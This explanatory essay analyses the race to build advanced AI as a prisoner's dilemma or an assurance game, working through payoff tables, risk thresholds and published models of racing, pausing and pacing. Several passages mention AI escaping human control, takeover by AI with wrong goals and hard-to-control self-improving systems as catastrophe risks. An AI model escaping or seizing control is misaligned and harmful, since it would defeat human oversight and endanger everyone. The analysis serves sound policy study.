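# Collective action problems that persist when all actors know the AI risk

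## What does it mean for everyone to know the risk and still race?

In a collective action problem, each actor makes the best choice for itself, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint. Overfishing and arms races are familiar cases, and the competition to build more powerful AI may be another. A company or state that builds such AI before its rivals stands to gain money and power, but if the technology escapes human control, the harm reaches everyone, including those who held back. Here, racing means developing AI at full speed, pausing means stopping the development of new capabilities, and pacing means limiting the speed of development so that safety work keeps up.

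Many of the developers racing to build AI in 2026 said they believed it was dangerous. On one Saturday in September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described every company and country as under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The leaders differed on what they could do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to one step by itself and wrote that two others needed coordination across the industry and between governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*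 (2026). The competition continued, although Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

The question is whether the leading developers and states would still race if all of them correctly believed that racing risks a shared catastrophe, and each knew that the others believed it.

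### Two games with different answers

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players are those making the choices, here companies or states. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It counts everything the player cares about, including profit, safety and the welfare of strangers, so a player who seeks the highest payoff is not necessarily selfish. In the table below, players A and B each decide whether to pause or race without knowing the other's decision.

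| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are only ranks, from 3 for the outcome a player likes best to 0 for the one it likes least. If both pause, each gets 2. If both race, each gets 1. If A races while B pauses, A gets 3 and B gets 0, and the top right cell shows the roles reversed.

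If B pauses, A gets 2 by pausing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had paused. Both racing is also the table's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A joint pause is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing.

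Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game defined by how each player ranks four outcomes. Each player likes racing alone best, then a joint pause, then a joint race, and likes pausing alone least. Both players know these rankings and reason correctly, and both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but racing is still the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

The game changes if the players prefer a joint pause to racing alone, perhaps because they fear what the technology might do even to its owner. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to each player and racing alone only 2. A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but still does better by racing if B races, because pausing alone remains the worst result. This is an assurance game, often called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. It has two equilibria,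 the joint pause and the joint race. Neither strategy is dominant, so A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do.

Commentators often conflate the two games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label in its title because any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that is true in both games. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rival had really stopped.

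Two older works extended this kind of reasoning to larger groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people will not act in their group's common interest unless the group is quite small or coercion "or some other special device" makes them. According to Ostrom, this claim became known as the zero contribution thesis. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) described herdsmen who keep adding animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it, because each bears only a fraction of the damage from each animal he adds. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, so by Olson's argument they should have a better chance than most groups of acting in their common interest. They could still fail, since the prisoner's dilemma in the table needs only two players.

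### Knowing, and knowing that others know

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Each student has heard this privately and may think she is the only one who has. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. Every student now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

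The extra layers can change what people do. In a puzzle from the same article, two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy diners reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if the other were the only messy one, that diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Neither could have started this reasoning without the announcement, even though both already knew what it said.

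Public statements about AI risk could work in the same way. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A worried researcher who sees the names of people from a rival company on a public statement has better evidence that they worry too than one who only suspects it.

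Common knowledge that AI is dangerous covers only one fact. Game theorists use the term complete information for a stronger condition, in which every player's options and payoffs are common knowledge. Even this does not guarantee a good result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher David Hume, who in 1740 described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, or a substantial part of the crop will rot. The farmer whose corn ripens later can foresee that if she helps first, her neighbour will not return the help, because he will have nothing more to gain from her and will want to avoid the work. She therefore does not help him, he does not help her, and both lose corn that they could have saved. Both farmers already know that unharvested corn rots, so warning them about it would not persuade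 either to help the other.

### Four things a developer might know

"Everyone knows the risk" can mean several things, and much confusion about AI races comes from mixing them up. It can mean that everyone knows the size of the danger, meaning how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. But people can agree that a danger exists without agreeing on its size. Two people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the danger differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approaching acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that society "might not be ready" for the rate of progress. Their statements may reflect the same estimate of the danger or very different ones.

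A developer also may or may not know its rivals' aims. A rival might put safety first and race only out of fear of losing, or it might want a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to let it impose terms on everyone else. Both kinds of rival can sincerely express the same view of the danger. Doubts about aims came up within hours of the September statements. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that a failure to do so would expose the appeal as a bid for "regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in the companies' own favour. He might be wrong about the companies' aims, but estimates of how dangerous AI is could not show that he is.

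In his essay, Amodei proposed limits on the rate of AI progress within democratic countries. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, he tied those limits to the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that if the companies slowed down by more than that lead, those projects would pull ahead. Applying this rule requires knowing how large the lead is, and that takes information about Chinese laboratories that a company can't get by studying its own models' failures.

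Developers who all know the risk may still not know what their rivals are doing. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if there were systems to verify it. Such systems do not yet exist. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the temptation to continue secretly is enormous because whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. It also said that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change who is in front. Taken at its word, Anthropic wants to pause with others rather than alone, but it cannot yet verify whether they have paused.

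Developers can know how large the danger is without knowing their rivals' aims, progress or current actions. Two developers might correctly agree that the next system carries a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Each could still be wrong about whether the other wants dominance or how close it is to finishing, and might not know whether the other stopped work last week.

Complete information narrows these gaps without closing all of them. Players know the danger and their rivals' aims, because both affect the payoffs, and they know about progress so far as it affects who is likely to win. They still don't know what the others are choosing. This doesn't matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better against either choice, but in an assurance game a player's best choice depends on what the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple, Liz and Robert, who have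 lost each other in a department store with four floors. They have the same goal and both know the building, but there are four equilibria, one for each floor where they might meet. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there, she will go only if she is confident enough that he will, and so on. Doubt about what others will do is called strategic uncertainty, and it can remain even when nobody doubts the facts or the payoffs.

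### A race in numbers

A simple numerical example lets us vary one kind of knowledge at a time. Two sides, which could be companies or states, each choose whether to race or pause. If only one side races, it builds the powerful AI first. If both race, each is equally likely to be first. Whoever builds it first causes a disaster with probability *p*, and the disaster harms both sides equally.

| Result | Payoff |
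|---|---|
| Building first, with no disaster | +1 |
| The other side builds first, with no disaster | −1 |
| Disaster, for each side | −9 |
| Both sides pause, for each side | 0 |

Both sides want to win, but both would much rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. Each ranks a joint pause between winning and losing, because a pause gives up the prize but removes the threat of a rival who holds it. The payoffs and the value of *p* are common knowledge, so each side knows exactly how dangerous the race is and knows that the other does too. But each has to choose without seeing what the other has chosen.

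## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

The AI race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In the numerical example, it depends on *p*, the chance that whoever builds first causes a disaster. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma if *p* is 5% and an assurance game if it is 20%.

With *p* = 5%, if A races while B pauses, A has a 95% chance of winning safely, worth +1, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, worth −9. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.50. B has a 95% chance of losing safely, worth −1, and the same 5% chance of disaster, so its expected payoff is −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.40. If both race, each is as likely to win as to lose, so the gains and losses from the contest cancel out and the risk of disaster leaves each with an expected payoff of −0.45.

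| *p* = 5% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −1.40, +0.50 |
| A races | +0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (+0.50 rather than 0) or races (−0.45 rather than −1.40). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets −0.45, though each would have gotten 0 if both had paused.

The same arithmetic with *p* = 20% gives a different game.

| *p* = 20% | B pauses | B races |
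|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| A races | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

If B pauses, A now does better to pause too, because it would lose 1.00 by racing alone. If B races, A still does better to race (−1.80 against −2.60). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria.

The switch comes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as a joint pause. Write *W* for the value of winning and |*D*| for the size of the loss in a disaster, here 1 and 9. Racing alone pays (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*| and a joint pause pays 0, so the game becomes an assurance game when

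*p* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

With these payoffs the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

No such switch happens when the rival is already racing, because the danger then exists whatever A does, and A's choice affects only who wins if there is no disaster. Racing raises A's chance of being first from zero to a half, so racing beats pausing by 0.95 when *p* is 5% and by 0.80 when *p* is 20%. The payoff for losing doesn't appear in the formula, so a worse defeat makes pausing alone more frightening but cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

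### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

The most detailed version of this case is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, is certain to arrive, and one of the two countries will have it first. Coming first is worth *G* more than coming second. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

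At equal speeds, each country has a 50% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its own chance and lowers its rival's to *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)*G* and loses *c*. Suppose *G* is 8 and accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 75%, a gain of 2. If *c* is 1, accelerating alone is worthwhile and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, it isn't worthwhile, and the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the assurance game above. Once one country has accelerated, the other loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so it is always better off accelerating in reply.

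Despite the report's title, the model contains both games. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, and that their incentives can favour cooperation if both think the risks outweigh the benefits. They give no value for *c*, so we can't tell from the model alone which game the two countries are playing.

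In a second version, the countries invest round after round, AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does each round brings a return from ordinary AI progress. Let *s* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country must settle on one pace for good, a joint baseline is an equilibrium when

((1 − *s*) / *s*) × ((0.5 − *x*)*G* − *c*) < *R*,

where *R* is how much more a country earns per round from a joint baseline than from accelerating alone. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, *R* has to exceed only 0.11. If the chance is 50%, *R* has to exceed 1. Restraint could therefore hold while AGI is distant and fail as it comes close, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger. The condition also requires careful development to earn more in the meantime than speeding past a careful rival,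 which would be surprising in a market that rewards the strongest model. Threats can loosen it. If each country will accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is unlikely enough in any single round, it is sufficient that a joint baseline earns more per round than joint acceleration.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma by defining each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while the other races becomes less secure. The formula has no term for disaster, because the paper treats strategic defeat as an immediate problem and loss of control over AI as a later one. The formula therefore guarantees that racing is the dominant strategy. This fairly describes a government that cares only about relative power, but such a government would not have taken the risk into account.

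*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a different argument for racing, one that counts the full cost of a disaster. It considers a race already under way, where each side assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy its system. A disaster would hurt the side that waited as much as the side that deployed, so its cost appears in the payoffs for both waiting and deploying and cancels out when a side compares them. As we saw in the column where B races, racing beats pausing by the same margin whether a disaster costs 9 or 9,000. Tan points out that RAND's model concerns the choice before the race begins, when each side can still hope that the other will hold back. I think the two results are compatible, because a larger disaster makes a joint pause easier to keep but gives a side no reason to stop if it expects its rival to carry on.

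### The case for the assurance game

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has long argued against the arms race comparison. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes three games. The first is the classic arms race, a prisoner's dilemma in which building weapons costs 1 and a player with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth 10. In the second, which she called the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so a player has no reason to build even if the other does. The third is halfway between them, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. A player who builds alone spends 1 and is equally likely to gain or lose 10, for an average of −1. If both build, each averages −6, and a player who holds back while the other builds gets −10. Each player therefore does best by doing whatever the other does.

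If we vary the chance of destruction in Grace's game, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at 45%. This is far above the 10% in our example because she treated extinction as no worse than conquest. She said that her numbers were made up, and she used them only to argue that it isn't obvious we are in an arms race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, derives the threshold given above. It responds in part to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a powerful AI and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. Such a figure could come from the formula, which gives a threshold of 50% if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning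 is good. The threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post also argues that AI company leaders' own estimates are already past the threshold. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability at 10% or more, while Altman has said that it is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it is probably not negligible. These estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because 10% is exactly at the threshold if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and "not zero" could mean a probability above or below almost any threshold. The estimates may also cover everything that could go wrong with AI over many years, whereas *p* is the chance that the winner of this particular race causes a disaster.

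A commenter on the post questioned the payoffs instead. Someone who expects the winner to shape the whole future by its own values might consider winning at least as good as extinction is bad. The commenter first set this aside because real decision-makers don't reason that way, but then thought of a more personal version. A leader who expects powerful AI to cure ageing might think that building it quickly would let them live for a very long time instead of dying. For that leader, *W* is large and the threshold is high.

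The current behaviour of companies and states can't show whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because rivals who expect each other to race will race in both. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) also distinguishes between racing and having incentives that make racing the best selfish move, since people can race without such incentives. Statements about what a developer would do if its rivals stopped are more informative, if they are sincere. Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, which is what a player in an assurance game would prefer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes a similar view of states, calling the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma".

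In *An easy coordination problem*, Grace asked what stops Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to pause, given that all four say AI poses a huge risk. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each man would want to break the agreement even if the others kept it, whereas in an assurance game the only obstacle would be his doubt that the others would keep it.

### When accurate beliefs change the game

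The idea that developers' beliefs decide which problem they face predates the current argument. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when a company would invest in safety if its competitors might not. They found that it would be more willing if it trusted the others to do so, expected everyone to gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody did, and expected to lose little by being the only careful company and gain little by being the only careless one. Because these conditions depend on the company's own expectations, some collective action problems rest on mistakes and can be solved by correcting them. Their examples of such mistakes include believing that safety risks can be ignored and overestimating how much companies' interests conflict.

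Suppose both sides think *p* is 5% when it is really 20%. They believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they race. Once both learn the truth, and each knows the other has learned it, the value of racing alone falls from +0.50 to −1.00 and a joint pause becomes an equilibrium, even though the technology and the rivalry are unchanged. Askell and colleagues noted that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, since any adjustment that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

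Both sides have to learn it, however. If A discovers that *p* is 20% while B still believes it is 5%, B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well. A's expected payoff from pausing alone also falls from −1.40 to −2.60, because a disaster would hit A even if only B raced. A now has more reason to want a joint pause, but still no reason to pause alone.

Learning the true value of *p* has much less effect if it is below the threshold. Suppose both sides thought *p* was 2% and discover that it is 8%. Each side's expected loss from a joint race quadruples, from 0.18 to 0.72. But racing alone is still worth +0.20, so racing remains dominant and both will race despite knowing the risk. Accurate information can even make things worse. If both sides believed *p* was 20% and had agreed to pause, finding out that it was 5% would give each of them a reason to break the agreement.

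Leaders may also learn about the danger of AI and the value of winning at the same time. The LessWrong post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that if Washington and Beijing both take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also both see that economic and military dominance is at stake. In the formula, *W* rises along with the perceived risk. If two sides discover that *p* is 20% and also that winning is worth 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 25% and they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that awareness of the risk will be enough to change the game. It is an argument about what leaders will want, so an estimate of *p* can't answer it.

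### How much depends on the assumptions

The example gives a joint pause a payoff of 0, which assumes that nothing changes while both sides wait. If a joint pause is worth *V* instead, the threshold becomes (*W* − *V*) / (*W* + |*D*|). A pause worth +0.3, perhaps because safety research advances, lowers the threshold from 10% to 7%. A pause worth −0.5, perhaps because people die of diseases that AI would have cured, raises it to 15%.

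In the second case, a joint race is worth more than −0.5 when *p* is below about 5.6%, so both sides prefer racing together to pausing together. Game theorists call this deadlock. Both sides race, and as they see it, they have no collective action problem to solve. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game of this kind. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both choose unsafe development and 1 each if both choose safe development. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster, and once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, two players who are always safe expect to earn more in total than two who are always unsafe. The deadlock then becomes a dilemma, because unsafe development is still the tempting choice in every round.

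A pause can also change *p*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing lets safety research catch up, but systems that are already too advanced remain dangerous in the meantime. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, pacing is the only one. The simple example has only the first two of these stages. These results hold even though the companies in the model care only about their own profits. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but under a simple version of the risk, racing can remain an equilibrium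 even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

The example also gives every racer the same *p*, but real developers often think they are the careful ones. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person sprints because she bets she can do it more safely than Bob, who might sprint anyway. Suppose A believes that its own system has a 5% chance of causing disaster and B's has a 20% chance. Racing is then worth +0.50 to A if B pauses. If B races, A gets −1.05 by racing and −2.60 by pausing, so A has even more reason to race than if both systems were equally safe. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and shows that it grows with the size of the disaster. B may believe the reverse, and each will then race to protect the world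 from the other. They can't both be right, but correcting the mistake need not end the race. If both learn that A's system is safer, A still does better by racing whatever B does, and B then does better by racing too (−1.20 against −1.40).

Racing may not be the best reply to a racing rival if one side's safety work helps the other. Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of its safety work carries over to its rival. In one case, a system that isn't under control has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The other side does best to put everything into safety, although this reduces its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because it gains more from getting a reckless winner halfway to full safety than from a chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on how much of the safety work the rival would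 use.

The analysis so far assumes that only the winner's system could cause a disaster. If the loser's system could cause one too, a second racer would add to the danger, and at a high enough *p* each side would do better to pause even if its rival raced. Game theorists call this harmony, because both sides pause without any agreement or assurance. Harmony can also arise when racing is expensive. In Grace's game, where building costs 1, it begins once the chance of destruction passes 90%. Her everyday example is that people all over the world avoid eating sand without having to negotiate, because they all know it isn't worth eating.

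The payoffs are guesses, and small changes in them matter most near the threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. This assumption is based on surveys of researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. The paper also stresses that states act on the harm they perceive, whatever the true harm may be. In our example, where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 5% risk gives a prisoner's dilemma and a 15% risk gives an assurance game. Two governments could accept the same survey results and still disagree about which game they were in, because one counted only extinction and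 the other counted any permanent loss of control.

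## Does a risk of extinction make racing irrational for each developer?

A developer can rationally join a race that risks extinction if it believes a rival will build powerful AI anyway, because staying out would not protect it from the danger the rival creates. Its decision depends on how much joining raises the chance of disaster, and that increase can be small even when the total risk of the race is large.

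The numerical example has so far mostly treated two racers as no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 12% risk of disaster and two create a higher risk, *q*, because each cuts corners to stay ahead or because the loser's system is dangerous too. At 12%, just above the switch point, A prefers to pause if B pauses. If B races and A pauses, A has an 88% chance of losing without a disaster and a 12% chance of disaster, so its expected payoff is −0.88 − 1.08 = −1.96. If A also races, its chances of winning and losing cancel out and its expected payoff is −9*q*.

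| Risk if both race | A joins | A pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −1.08 | −1.96 |
| 15% | −1.35 | −1.96 |
| 21.8% | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| 30% | −2.70 | −1.96 |

Pausing is better for A only if the risk with two racers is above about 21.8%, so A's entry would have to add almost 10 percentage points. That is a large increase, but it could happen. If both developers finish their systems and each system has an independent 12% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is 22.6%, just enough to make pausing better for A.

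More generally, write *p* for the risk from one racer, |*D*| for the size of the disaster and *L* for how bad it is to lose, here 1. Joining a race against a committed rival pays when

(*q* − *p*)|*D*| < (1 − *p*)*L*.

The left side is the added risk multiplied by the damage. The right side is what A stands to lose if the rival wins safely. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as losing, instead of nine times, an added risk of 0.9 percentage points would be enough to keep A out. But if A's entry adds no risk, the left side is zero and A joins however bad the disaster would be.

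Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A state that puts its own survival first will build, because 10% is less than 20%. The same state would hold back if it thought the chance of China building was 5%.

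### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman still think that racing is against the racers' own interests. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are true, the race is too dangerous to enter.

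A race could lead to war, because a nuclear power that expects the leader's AI to disarm it has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the work is finished. If that rival can steal the research instead, it keeps pace and the leader gains no advantage. Katzke and Futerman see only three exceptions: the rival hasn't noticed what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival expects to win. They consider secrecy unlikely, and a rival that hasn't noticed gives nobody a reason to race. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

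The winner would also find its AI unusually hard to control. A lead large enough to overwhelm any army probably requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to develop new safeguards, and a system that powerful would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Even if the safeguards work, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over others, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end democracy in the United States.

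A racer could avoid a rival's attack on its data centres by staying out of the race. The threat to democracy makes winning less attractive, but this matters less than it might seem if the rival is already racing. Suppose that winning is worth nothing to A, and that the risk is 12% whether or not A joins. A still does better by joining (−1.52) than by pausing (−1.96), because losing is worse than a win that is worth nothing.

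Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, revise the payoffs of the usual prisoner's dilemma step by step. They begin with 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. They then lower the payoff for a joint race to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. These include a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, an accumulation of shocks that societies can't absorb, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend would directly address only the first. A race also shortens the time for that work. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI systems before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer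 from stopping when it gets a bad result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring a decisive lead. If AI ability came in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the gap grew that wide. AI that rapidly improved itself might open a large gap, but it would also be harder to control, and no country would hold the advantage if none could control it. They consider all of this uncertain, so they make only a modest reduction. Finally, they raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

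In all four of their tables, however, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. They keep the payoff for being left behind at 0, although doubts about the winner's prize should also make defeat less frightening. Reducing the fear of defeat could matter more than the change they made. If winning and losing were worth only +0.2 and −0.2 in our example, the added risk needed to keep A out would fall from almost 10 percentage points to 2.

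### The suicide region

Tan comes to the opposite conclusion from a model of the last stage of a race, when two sides are deciding whether to deploy. Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the damage to each side if it isn't, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the side that comes second. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
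- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines and cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. There, each side deploys although it expects to lose, because it expects to lose even more by letting the other side go first.

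Suppose deployment has an 88% chance of being safe, the deployment cost is 1 and the follower gets nothing. Each side will then deploy once the prize is worth more than 1.14. If a disaster means a loss of 9 for each side, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 2.36. If the loss is 90, that threshold rises to 13.41. In this model, a worse disaster leaves the point at which the sides deploy at 1.14 but widens the suicide region, because deployments that would have been worthwhile now have a negative expected value for both sides.

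Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike survives as long as its opponent doesn't strike either, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the AI model, waiting doesn't protect either side, because the other side deploys instead. Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable AI accident) would not end the race by itself, even if it convinced everyone that the damage could be greater than they had thought. That prediction holds only if the two sides learn nothing from the accident about how much risk a second hurried project adds. If they learned that it makes a disaster more likely, each would have a new reason to stay out.

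Sharing the prize works better in the model because it reduces what a side loses by coming second. If both sides get half, neither gains anything by going first. A smaller share for the follower can be enough to delay deployment until it is worthwhile for the two sides combined, counting the damage to both. With the numbers above, the follower needs 34% of the prize if a disaster costs each side 9, and 48% if it costs 90. Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute very large profits from AI. However, money is easier to divide than military dominance, and a winner strong enough to impose terms on everyone may not keep its promise. Another remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 2*D*, the damage to both sides. Tan accepts that no company or state could put up enough money to cover global ruin, and sees liability as more useful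 for disasters that people survive.

Verification helps at first. If inspectors can show that a rival is years away from being able to deploy, the leader can wait until its own system is worth deploying. But in the final phase, a side that learns from inspections that its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system immediately, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that the side about to lose has less reason to rush.

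### Would the rival race anyway?

The two camps differ mainly in whether they treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, as Tan does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race, because they don't think any real opponent is. In their view, a country that races provokes its opponent to race too, by giving it a reason to fear defeat and perhaps also by convincing it that joint restraint is impossible.

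In the example, A needs some influence over B for pausing to be the better choice, but it doesn't have to be confident that B will stop. Suppose that the risk is 15% if both race, and that B will certainly race if A does. A's payoff from racing is then −1.35. Its payoff from pausing is −1.96 if B races anyway and 0 if B pauses too, so A should pause if doing so brings the chance of B racing below about 69%.

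Whether real rivals can be influenced this much depends on politics, and there is little evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that countries were not yet racing to artificial general intelligence. They pointed out that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They also cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in China's public statements or spending for the claim that it was racing. If they were right, the United States could have drawn China into a race by starting one. But this evidence covers governments in only one year, and it doesn't show how a government would respond once it believed that its rival was close to building artificial general intelligence.

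A developer's position in the race also affects how much risk it adds. In Tan's model, the follower can deploy as soon as the leader hesitates, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind must catch up first. A leader whose system is at the limit of what safety research can handle can slow to the pace of that research, and nobody is in danger until the rival catches up. If the risk beyond that limit is high enough, the leader does better by slowing down, even if its rival never does and the race resumes once the rival has caught up. Because the leader is creating most of the current danger, it can't justify its speed by saying that the danger would exist anyway.

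### Companies and the public's losses

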